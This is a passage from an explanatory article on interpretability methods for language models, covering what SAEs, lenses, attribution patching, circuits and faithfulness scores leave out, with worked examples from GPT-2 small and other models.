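# What interpretability methods leave out of language models, and what the omissions can hide

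## What can an interpretability analysis leave out?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks. A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, and anyone who runs the model can record every number it computes. But the numbers are unlabeled, and a large model produces too many to read one by one. Researchers therefore look for descriptions that people can understand, such as that one direction in the model's internal state represents French text, or that a small group of components determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. Many hope to use these descriptions to find faults, including dangerous ones, that would not show up in a model's answers.

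Most published analyses describe only part of the network. Researchers may leave out certain tokens or layers, hold some components fixed while they study others, or keep a remainder that their method cannot explain. They usually have good practical reasons. But a partial description can look just like a complete one, so readers need to know what is missing before they can judge it.

### One token's path through a transformer

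Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Many models place a special BOS (beginning-of-sequence) token before the first one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses the phrase "The keys on the cabinet" as an example of subject–verb agreement. The next word should be "are" rather than "is", because the subject is "keys". The model predicts that word at the position of the last token, "cabinet".

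It starts by looking up a vector, or list of numbers, for "cabinet". This is the embedding, and it reflects the token itself (in some models also its place in the text) but nothing about the neighbouring words. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Each layer makes two additions, one from attention and one from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the update roughly as follows, with H for the residual stream at all positions:

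H′ = H + Attention(H)

H″ = H′ + MLP(H′)

Layers only add to the residual stream, so what an early layer adds is still there at the end unless a later layer cancels it.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads. A head compares the vector at "cabinet" with the vectors at "cabinet" and every earlier position, and turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, called the attention pattern. It then copies transformed content from each position in proportion to its weight. In this phrase, the pattern might put most of the weight on "keys", and the copied content might be that the subject is plural.

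The MLP works on each position separately. It passes the vector through many nonlinear neurons, so doubling the input doesn't necessarily double the output. At "cabinet", an MLP could use the information that the subject is plural to make plural verbs more likely.

Diagrams also often leave out normalisation. Before each attention or MLP step, most transformers divide the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so if one part of the vector grows, every other part is smaller after the division.

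After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at "cabinet" into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns those scores into probabilities. Researchers usually reduce the behaviour they are studying to one number, such as the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is".

### The main methods

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a named property from a layer's activations, the values the network computes there for a given input. If a probe can tell singular from plural subjects at layer 6, the information is present there, but this does not show that the model uses it. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) grade claims about a model's features from mere presence up to a full explanation of the computation, and they put a successful probe near the lower end.

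Another technique, the logit lens, treats an intermediate layer as if it were the last one. The researcher takes the residual stream partway through the model, applies the final output matrix, and looks at which words score highest. This can show roughly where "are" starts to score higher than "is". It is less useful for information that later layers have yet to convert into something like an output word.

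Activation patching tests whether a component affects a model's output. The researcher runs the model on "The keys on the cabinet" and on "The key on the cabinet", then copies one component's activation from the second run into the first. If the preference for "are" falls, that component was carrying something relevant. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, so testing every connection this way is slow. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once, but less accurately. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues found that its simplest version underestimates effects in the earliest parts of the network. Both methods depend on the choice of input pairs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) points out that patching will miss a critical component if its activation differs from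 one pair to the next but is the same within each pair. Here, it would miss a component that recognises "cabinet" as a noun to ignore, because both sentences contain "cabinet".

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address a different difficulty, which is that single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things. An SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, picked from a large dictionary. For an activation x, Marks and colleagues write:

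x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a feature's direction, each f is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Training pushes most of the f values to zero. The last term, ε, is the error, which is the part of x that the other terms don't capture. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M, a small research model, the error made up 1–15% of the variance of the activations.

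A transcoder looks similar but approximates a computation, using sparse features to predict an MLP's output from its input. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains that transcoders are attractive because the direct connections between their features become linear once the attention patterns are fixed, which makes it much easier to say how much one feature contributed to another.

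A circuit is a subset of a model's components thought to carry out a given behaviour. The components can be whole attention heads and MLPs, single neurons, or SAE features. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits that contain 1–2% of the model's connections and recover at least 85% of its performance on the task. An attribution graph is similar but covers a single output on a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build these graphs from transcoder features, the prompt's token embeddings, error nodes and the output.

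### Four ways to omit something

Researchers can exclude some of a network's activations before applying a method. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models for *Gemma Scope*, but collected no activations from beginning-of-sequence, end-of-text or padding tokens. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) excluded the begin and end tokens for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. For *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen Team filtered out activations with extremely large norms, which in two of its models came mostly from the first token. Whole layers can be missing too. Gemma Scope covers every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models but only three of the 46 layers in the largest, and He and colleagues list earlier SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 that each covered a single layer.

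This kind of omission is hard to notice from the results because the quality scores often leave out the same material. Lieberum and colleagues, for example, also masked special tokens when they computed their metrics. But attention can still carry information from an excluded token to later ones, so an analysis can depend on that token at every position it covers. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that replacing first-token activations with their SAE reconstructions did unusual damage to GPT-2 small's predictions in the layers where those activations are very large.

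Other parts stay in the analysis but are held at a fixed value. Ameisen and colleagues record the attention patterns and normalisation divisors on a given prompt, then treat them as constants. Their graphs show what content moved from one position to another, but not why a head attended where it did. On a multiple-choice question, the graphs can therefore miss how the model picked its answer. When Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature, their linear version of the model often got the size of the later effects badly wrong, and they suspect that fixing the divisors was the reason. A description with parts held fixed is most reliable for the prompt it came from, and less reliable for predicting what would happen if something changed.

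An analysis can also leave components running without explaining what they do. These components still compute and respond to changes the researcher makes elsewhere. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tests a circuit of MLP neurons for arithmetic while the attention heads, and all MLP neurons before layer 16, operate normally. SAE errors can have the same effect if the researcher keeps them in the circuit, since each error term restores exactly what the features missed. If the unexplained components do most of the computation, the circuit will still appear to succeed, and the researcher may wrongly credit the components that were explained.

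Researchers also prune parts that look too small to matter. Ameisen and colleagues say that their default settings remove about nine nodes in ten and reduce the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers judge how much to prune by how readable they want the graph to be. On one prompt about an acronym, a 236-node graph scored 0.87 on the paper's measure of how much of the important input it accounted for, the default 55-node graph scored 0.70, and a 27-node graph scored 0.58. In a case study, Marks and colleagues cut a circuit to 86 nodes so that they could label it by hand, and it kept only about a fifth of the model's performance.

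Pruning can hide a large effect made up of many small ones, and it can also hide components that act as backups. An attention head that matters only when another fails will look unimportant in a test that changes one head at a time. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had to alter a surprisingly large number of heads to change one prediction. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to a token, later heads take over. When they froze the other heads' patterns, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. Attribution graphs also leave out features at zero by default, although Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku answers some questions because other features have switched off its "can't answer" features.

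A single study often combines several of these omissions. An attribution graph, for example, treats attention patterns as fixed and contains error nodes, and people read a pruned version of it.

### What the faithfulness score counts

The usual test of a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and see how well the model still does. To ablate a component is to replace its activation with something uninformative: zero, its average over a dataset, or its value on a different input. Marks and colleagues define faithfulness as:

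F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m measures the behaviour, M is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every component ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the empty circuit. Scores can go above 1, for instance when the ablation removes components that worked against the right answer. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) applies the same formula to refusal and flattery and leaves scores above 1 unchanged.

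The choice of ablation affects every term except m(M). Setting a component to zero can push a model outside its normal range and, as Hanna and colleagues explain, break it even when the component was unimportant. They instead use activations from a contrasting input, while Marks and colleagues use average activations. Two papers can therefore report the same F even though they tested their circuits in rather different ways.

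What matters most for omissions is which components count as "everything else". The following example uses invented numbers.

*Example (invented numbers): one circuit, two scores*

*A researcher measures agreement as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The full model scores 4.0, and with everything ablated it scores 0. The researcher finds a circuit of SAE features and tests it twice.*

*In one run the SAE errors and other unexplained parts keep running, and only the remaining features are ablated. The score is 3.6, so F = (3.6 − 0) / (4.0 − 0) = 0.9.*

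*In the other run the unexplained parts are ablated too. The score is 1.2, so F = (1.2 − 0) / (4.0 − 0) = 0.3.*

Both results are correct. The 0.9 shows that the discarded features hardly matter while the unexplained parts are still running, and the 0.3 is the result for the explained features alone. The gap doesn't show that the unexplained parts produce the other 2.4 points on their own, because the circuit may need signals from them, or removing them may disrupt the normalisation and damage features that were working properly. But a paper that reports 0.9 without mentioning what was left running makes the circuit look much better than its features alone justify.

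A related problem in the arithmetic study is that a circuit with no neurons could score above zero, because the baseline ablates all attention heads and MLP neurons while the circuit test leaves the heads and early neurons intact. In a made-up example, if the model still scored 2.0 out of 4.0 with every neuron from layer 16 onwards ablated, an empty circuit would have an F of 0.5.

Even a strict faithfulness score only shows what the circuit can do without the rest of the model. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) notes that the intact model may not depend much on the circuit, since other components may compensate when it is removed. For this reason, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) adds a reverse test, completeness, which ablates the circuit and keeps everything else. An ideal circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

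The table lists the main exclusions and the reasons that researchers give for them.

| Omitted part | Methods that omit it | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| BOS and end-of-text tokens | SAE training by Lieberum and colleagues and He and colleagues | None given alongside the rule |
| Activations with very large norms | SAE training in *Qwen-Scope* | Keeps the reconstruction objective stable |
| Most layers of a large model | Many SAE studies | Cost of training |
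| Components before layer 2 | Faithfulness tests by Marks and colleagues | They handle specific tokens, which differ in the test data |
| Attention heads and early MLP neurons | Circuit test in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* | For the neurons: they come before the layers where the computation starts |
| Attention patterns and normalisation divisors | Attribution graphs | Makes the links between features linear |
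| Reconstruction error | SAEs and transcoders | Current dictionaries do not capture it |
| Nodes and edges with little influence | Circuits and attribution graphs | The full graph is too large to read |
| Inactive features | Attribution graphs | Keeps the number of features manageable |

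## Why are embeddings and early layers often skipped?

Researchers skip the layers nearest the input for several unrelated reasons. Tools that turn activations into words produce mostly noise there, the fast version of patching can be inaccurate there, and training an SAE for every layer takes a lot of compute. Many researchers also think early layers only prepare the input for the more interesting computation that follows. Newer methods have weakened some of these reasons, but some recent studies still start a quarter of the way into the model.

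### Reading early layers as words

The logit lens comes from a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, by a writer who uses the name nostalgebraist. For a residual stream vector h at any layer, it computes:

word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(h))

W is the model's output matrix, norm is its final normalisation step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Applying this formula to earlier layers assumes that they store information in the same format as the last layer.

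The logit lens decodes every layer with the model's output matrix, which works worst near the input. The residual stream starts as the embedding of the current token, while the output matrix is trained to decode vectors that describe the next one. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the logit lens's top tokens in early layers came mostly from outside the 1,000 most common. This is probably weak evidence about the model, because tens of thousands of tokens fall outside the top 1,000 and a nearly random reading would usually pick one of them.

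Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, added a correction. For each layer they train a translator, which multiplies h by a matrix A and adds a constant b before the usual output step:

word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(Ah + b))

Training adjusts A and b until these probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens favoured some words over others until the very end of the network, and the tuned lens largely removed this bias.

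*Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two lenses on 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model. The table shows how often each lens's top word was correct.

| Point in the model | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Layer 0 (the first) | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Layer 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Layer 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| Layer 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| Layer 11 (the last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

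The tuned lens at least doubles the scores in the first few layers, but they stay low. The lens is therefore probably only part of the problem, since the model has usually not computed a next-word prediction by layer 3.

The correction can matter a lot for individual circuits. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a model gets from "best of times" to "worst". The logit lens shows the relevant components only at layers 9–11, but the tuned lens shows a unit at layer 3 already promoting "worst" and one at layer 5 that reads as "opposite". Someone using only the logit lens would have placed the start of the computation about six layers too late.

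A trained translator could also add patterns that the activations do not contain. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* tested for this and concluded that the tuned lens's early readings did reflect information in those layers. But the tuned lens does not always improve on the logit lens. *LatentLens* (2026) compared the two on image tokens in four combinations of language model and image encoder. The tuned lens made 1.8 percentage points more of the tokens interpretable in one combination and did worse in the other three.

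Both lenses are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, covers them alongside a newer method, the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic developed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They calculate how a small change to a layer's vector would change the final-layer vectors at the same position and later ones, then average the result over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J, which they use instead of a trained translator. They then compute softmax(W · norm(Jh)). The top words are those the vector tends to make the model say, now or later in the text.

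The Jacobian lens gives meaningful readings at some depths where the logit lens does not. But in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, its readings are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the lens may fail at those depths, or that the early layers may hold nothing of the kind it is meant to detect.

One of their experiments provides evidence on this without using the lens. They blended the embeddings of two country names and put the mixture into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as they changed the proportions. From about layer 38, a third of the way through, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. Something changes at that depth, but this does not show that the early layers are empty. The lens only detects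 single-token words that the model might say, and early layers may hold other kinds of information.

There is little evidence about the Jacobian lens outside Anthropic's models. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, predicts that it will be "useful (but limited)" for investigating odd behaviour. In *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a self-described beginner found that the logit lens outperformed it at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. That result deserves little weight because the test used at most 150 text sequences and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2.

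### Estimating the effects of early components

The lenses show what a layer contains, while patching tests whether those contents affect the model's output. Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every component. Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*), so patching each one would take 2.7 billion runs.

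Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced, replaces those runs with an estimate:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

Here a is the component's activation on the original prompt, a′ is its activation on the contrasting prompt, and m is the measure of behaviour. The gradient ∂m/∂a is the rate at which m changes when a changes slightly. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every component at once.

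The formula assumes that m changes at a constant rate from a to a′. Attention often breaks this assumption. Suppose a head divides its attention between "keys" and one other token, and the score for "keys" is 6 higher. The head then gives "keys" 99.8% of its attention. On the contrasting prompt, the score for "keys" is 2 lower than the other token's, and its share is 12%. Real patching would show a fall of 88 percentage points. But at a gap of 6 the attention is saturated, meaning that a small change in the score barely changes the attention. The formula extends that tiny rate of change over the whole distance and predicts a fall of 2 points.

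Integrated gradients correct this by averaging the gradient at several steps between the two values. With five evenly spaced steps, the estimated fall in this example becomes 78 points. Hanna and colleagues apply the same idea to the connections between components. They blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in five steps and average the gradients. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits were at least as faithful as those from plain attribution patching. Circuits from real patching were sometimes more faithful than both.

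Kramár and colleagues fix saturation differently. When a patch changes a head's queries or keys, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use gradients only for the rest of the network. They also found that attribution patching misses components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. For example, a component might raise the correct answer's score by 5.0 directly and lower it by 4.5 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.5. If the estimate overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the total comes out at 0.05, and the component looks unimportant. To fix this, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

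Attribution patching's straight-line estimates are particularly prone to error for early components because so much of the network comes after them. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traced most of the error to how the later network responds to a patch. The curvature of that response was 2–66 times larger than the curvature at the patched component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) describes the first MLP in GPT-2 small as an "extended embedding" and cites earlier work by Nanda showing that the estimates can be unstable there. It adds that large activations and normalisation distort the estimates for the residual stream.

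Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching with real patching on a task in which the model must identify who received an object. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation between the two was 0.006. Their own method replaces attribution patching's gradients with coefficients that treat attention weights and normalisation divisors as constants. It raised the correlation to 0.956 with the same amount of computation, though the improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

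However, the errors are sometimes larger in later layers than in early ones. In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found the largest errors for attention heads in layers 11–15, near the middle of the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, reports that for some perturbations the estimates were reasonable in early layers but increasingly too low in later ones. Estimates can also be too high. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) found that estimates for connections were on average about twice the real effects.

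Researchers can now correct doubtful estimates with fairly little compute. Zhang and Wang add a second term to the formula to account for the curvature, and use its size to flag unreliable scores. In one GPT-2 test, correcting only the flagged components gave 97% of the benefit with 28% of the compute. One flagged head, in layer 4, ranked seventh by real patching but 27th by attribution patching. On models of about 8 billion parameters or more, their correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours per task, while integrated gradients for each head would have taken about 25 GPU-days. Poor estimates are therefore no longer a good reason to leave out early layers, although a study that uses the plain formula may still miss components there. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still describes both the plain and integrated versions.

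### Training SAEs at one middle layer

SAE studies skip early layers mainly because of where researchers choose to train the SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues observed in 2024 that work on newer models normally used the residual stream at a single layer. In October 2026, Zeng, Fu and colleagues still described training at a layer about three-quarters of the way through the model as standard practice in *ScopeSAE*, and they trained their own single-layer comparison SAEs at layer 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

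A reasonable argument for skipping embeddings and early layers is that an SAE at a middle layer can pick up whatever earlier layers left in the residual stream. But the SAE cannot show how those layers produced it, and it will miss anything they wrote that another layer cancelled before that point.

Layers are also skipped because covering them takes a lot of computing power and storage. Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% of the computing power that went into training GPT-3, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations (roughly 20 million gigabytes). For Gemma 2 9B, the activations from one location in one layer took up about 100 tebibytes. Zeng and colleagues also point out that SAEs trained separately at each layer have no shared set of features, which makes layers hard to compare.

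Zeng and colleagues designed their method to avoid relying on a fixed layer. For each token, it selects the layer whose activation seems to matter most for predicting the next word, and it trains one SAE on all the selected activations. But it can only choose from layers 3 to 11. They took this range from an earlier method and justify it with a finding that early layers mostly handle detokenization, the assembly of words from token pieces. The results therefore cannot show how often an earlier layer would have been the best choice. The method also selects layers by using gradients to estimate the effect of setting the whole activation to zero, and this linear estimate may be inaccurate for such a large change.

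Like Gemma Scope, other open releases now cover every layer of a model. Llama Scope (He et al.) covers Llama-3.1-8B, and Gemma Scope 2 (McDougall et al.) covers the Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

Gemma Scope covers every layer, but not equally. Its largest dictionaries, with about a million features, exist only at layers 5, 12 and 19 of the 26-layer model and layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 42-layer one. The SAEs for the instruction-tuned model, which is closer to what people use, cover the same three layers of 42. The paper's main figure on how well the SAEs balance accuracy against sparsity shows one middle layer from each model, and an appendix shows the rest. Researchers can still study early layers in these models, but with smaller dictionaries.

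### What early layers do

A tokenizer may split an uncommon word or a name into several pieces, and the embedding of the last piece contains no information about the others. In detokenization, early attention heads combine the pieces so that the vector at the last piece can represent the whole word. Researchers also think early MLPs look up stored facts about a token or name, such as which sport an athlete plays. An analysis that starts after this point takes the word's identity and some of its meaning as given.

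Some correct predictions already appear in the earliest layers. *Darkness Visible* uses the tuned lens to record the first layer at which the correct next word ranks top. For 6.2% of tokens, such as "Lincoln" after "Abraham", this happened at layer 0, more than at any later layer. The next four layers added only 1.2–1.4% each, and the numbers rose again from layer 5. A study that began at layer 3 would not see the layer-0 predictions form, although most correct predictions first appeared later.

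The early layers of many models also produce massive activations, a few extremely large values that can distort later measurements. Because of these, researchers have excluded whole tokens as well as layers.

How much an omission matters depends on the research question. Leaving the first two layers running, as Marks and colleagues did in their faithfulness tests, may be fine for studying how a model chooses between "is" and "are" once it has recognised the subject. It is a bigger problem for studying how the model recognises a particular name or phrase, because much of that recognition may happen in the layers left out.

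### Features that only repeat the token

The embedding causes a different problem for SAEs at later layers, because they have to reconstruct it along with the rest of the activation. Many of their features end up mostly indicating the current token, which is already visible in the text.

*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) moves this job to a separate lookup table with one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The reconstruction of an activation a at token t becomes:

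â = W_dec · f(a) + b + W_lookup(t)

The first two terms are the usual sum of features and the usual constant. The third is the table's vector for the token t, which is the same wherever t appears. The features can then mainly represent what the context adds. Finding the active features works as before, but rebuilding the activation now requires knowing the token.

Each table entry is initialized to the activation that the model produces for a text containing only the BOS token and that entry's token. At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, where the paper compares several SAEs, this activation already includes everything the earlier layers do to the token when it has no context. The table therefore absorbs some early computation as well as the embedding. It speeds up training and improves the final result, but it doesn't explain how the early layers produced each activation. And because it looks up only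 one token at a time, the ordinary features still have to represent words that the model has assembled from several tokens.

The comparison does not show how much the most basic type of SAE would gain from an added table, because a human error left that table untrained.

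## What is lost when a circuit sets aside MLPs or holds attention fixed?

Many circuit studies explain either the attention heads or the MLPs, but not both. Those that explain the heads let the MLPs run as normal, and those that explain the MLPs treat the attention patterns as given. Either choice makes the work much easier. But a circuit of attention heads doesn't show how the MLPs change the information that the heads move, and a circuit with fixed attention can't explain why the heads attend where they do.

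### A circuit made only of attention heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, described what became the most studied circuit in a language model. They studied sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small has to complete it with the indirect object, "Mary". They measured performance as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

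A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that is left. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small does roughly this with 26 of its 144 attention heads:

- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John" and attend to the first one. Previous-token heads and induction heads work together to detect the same repetition in another way.
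- S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
- Name-mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.
- Negative name movers push against the right answer, and backup name movers take over if the main name movers stop working.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

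All twelve MLPs kept running during this test. The main experiments never changed the MLPs, the normalisation steps or the embeddings. Wang and colleagues found connections between heads with path patching, which recalculates any MLPs that lie between the two heads. An arrow from one head to another in their diagram can therefore include computation by the MLPs between them.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues knocked out the MLPs one at a time. Without the first MLP, the logit difference changed sign, so "John" had the higher logit. Knocking out any other single MLP seemed to have little effect. But when they knocked out all eleven later MLPs together, the logit difference fell to −1.1, even though every attention head was still running. That is −31% on the scale where the 26-head circuit scores 87%.

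As Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest, the first MLP seems to extend the embedding, so later heads probably read each name in the form that this MLP gives it. One of the tests in *Interpretability in the Wild* depends on this. To check that name-mover heads copy names, Wang and colleagues used each name's vector after the first MLP instead of the raw embedding. The three heads ranked the right name among their top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

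The later MLPs are harder to interpret. They may share part of the task, so that the others can compensate when any one is removed. Alternatively, removing eleven MLPs at once may disturb the residual stream so much that the attention heads stop working properly. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Wang and colleagues left the question for future work.

It made sense to begin with attention, because only attention heads move information between positions, and this task depends on comparing names at different positions. Earlier researchers had also made progress with small transformers that have no MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues point to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a 2021 paper that studied attention models in depth by separating what a head copies from why it attends where it does. It also described induction heads. If "Aunt Sally" appears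 early in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, an induction head attends to the earlier "Sally" and makes the model more likely to predict "Sally" next.

Other studies did include MLPs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares the methods of seven earlier papers. Three treat both heads and MLPs as possible circuit components, and two use heads alone. One of those two is the indirect-object study. The other explains how a model completes Python docstrings, but that model has no MLPs to leave out.

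Later descriptions of the circuit can easily omit the fact that MLPs were left out. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a GPT-5 summary that calls the circuit "largely attention-driven" and credits it to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. Wang and colleagues searched for components only among the attention heads, so their experiments don't support the claim that the circuit is largely attention-driven.

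The circuit was incomplete even among the heads. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the main name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backups took over. They then looked for sets of circuit heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model very differently. The worst set they found produced a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's performance, closer than the 26-head circuit, although other tests more easily showed that it was incomplete. A high faithfulness score was therefore not enough to identify the better explanation.

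### How the ablation method changes the score

The 87% also depends on how Wang and colleagues ablated components. Miller and colleagues list six choices researchers make in testing a circuit, including which components they ablate, what they replace them with, and at which token positions. The seven papers they compare all differ from one another in at least one of these choices.

Researchers can test a circuit by ablating whole components or only the connections between them. Ablating a head changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating a connection changes what only one of them receives. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues reran the test with several variations.

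| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, though the difference was statistically clear only for whole heads |
| Ablate at every token position instead of those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Calculate the replacement averages from more prompts | Higher |
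| Use only sentences that name the giver first ("John and Mary") | Higher |
| Average the percentages for each prompt, instead of taking one percentage from the averages | Much higher |

The version that best matches the original hypothesis ablates connections at specific positions. Its median score was well over 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues argue that Wang and colleagues would have had much less confidence in the circuit if they had seen such scores, and might have included different connections.

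The order of averaging can greatly change the percentage a circuit appears to recover. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit has 3.0 and 1.0. The averages are 2.25 for the model and 2.0 for the circuit, so the circuit recovers 89%. But the percentages for the individual prompts are 75% and 200%, which average to about 138%. If the full model's difference on a prompt is close to zero, the percentage for that prompt can be very large. Miller and colleagues found a few percentages in the tens of thousands.

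Those outliers come partly from dividing by small numbers, but scores on ordinary prompts also varied widely. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit matches the model fairly well on average but not on many individual prompts.

Some of these differences come from avoidable mistakes. Researchers who describe a circuit as a set of connections should test it by ablating connections. But other choices have no single right answer, because they change what the circuit has to do. Replacing activations with their averages removes whatever varies between the prompts and keeps whatever they share. In the indirect-object test, the averages still carry the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to select the right one. Setting activations to zero would remove that information too, so the circuit would also have to include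 whatever makes the model produce a name at all.

Miller and colleagues show that whether a connection belongs in a circuit can depend on how researchers ablate it. They use tiny transformers built from short programs, so the correct algorithm is known. In one of them, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zeroing this connection breaks the model, but replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection belongs in the circuit only when ablation means zeroing. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods against the circuit that includes this connection, and the methods appeared to make errors. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit that matched how those methods ablate, all three could recover it perfectly.

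### Circuits that ignore token position

Wang and colleagues specified the position at which each head acts. Automatic methods often give each connection one score for the whole prompt, usually by adding up its scores at every position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can go wrong. If a connection scores 100 at one position and −100 at another, its total is zero and the method leaves it out of the circuit. A connection with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

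On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, a ranking of connections that allows scores to cancel across positions and one that doesn't differed by 17.1% in their top 1%. When a single ranking method was applied to different subsets of the data, the top 1% differed by only 3.9%. For the problem of many small effects, the corresponding figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

Ignoring position changes which connections researchers select, but these numbers don't show that it makes the resulting circuit worse. Haklay and colleagues provide better evidence that it does with another task, in which GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Circuits that distinguished between positions had orders of magnitude fewer connections than ordinary ones and were about as faithful. On the indirect-object task and a gender-bias task, which they also ran on the much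 larger Llama-3-8B, position-aware circuits were again highly faithful at much smaller sizes.

Real prompts differ in length, which makes it hard to match positions across them. Haklay and colleagues had a language model divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt corresponds to "Black Plague" in another. When they also gave the labelling model information about which tokens most influenced the model under study, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human labels. The method works only if the spans come in the same order in every prompt. Haklay and colleagues include the MLPs as possible components at every position, so the method does not require setting them aside.

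### Explaining MLPs with attention held fixed

Ameisen and colleagues make the opposite choice to Wang and colleagues. Their attribution graphs describe a "local replacement model", which they build for each prompt in three steps.

1. They replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the imitated MLP output at that layer and all later ones. The imitated output at layer 3, for example, is:

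   ŷ₃ = W₁→₃ a₁ + W₂→₃ a₂ + W₃→₃ a₃

Here a₁ is the list of feature activations at layer 1, and W₁→₃ is a matrix that turns them into a contribution to layer 3.

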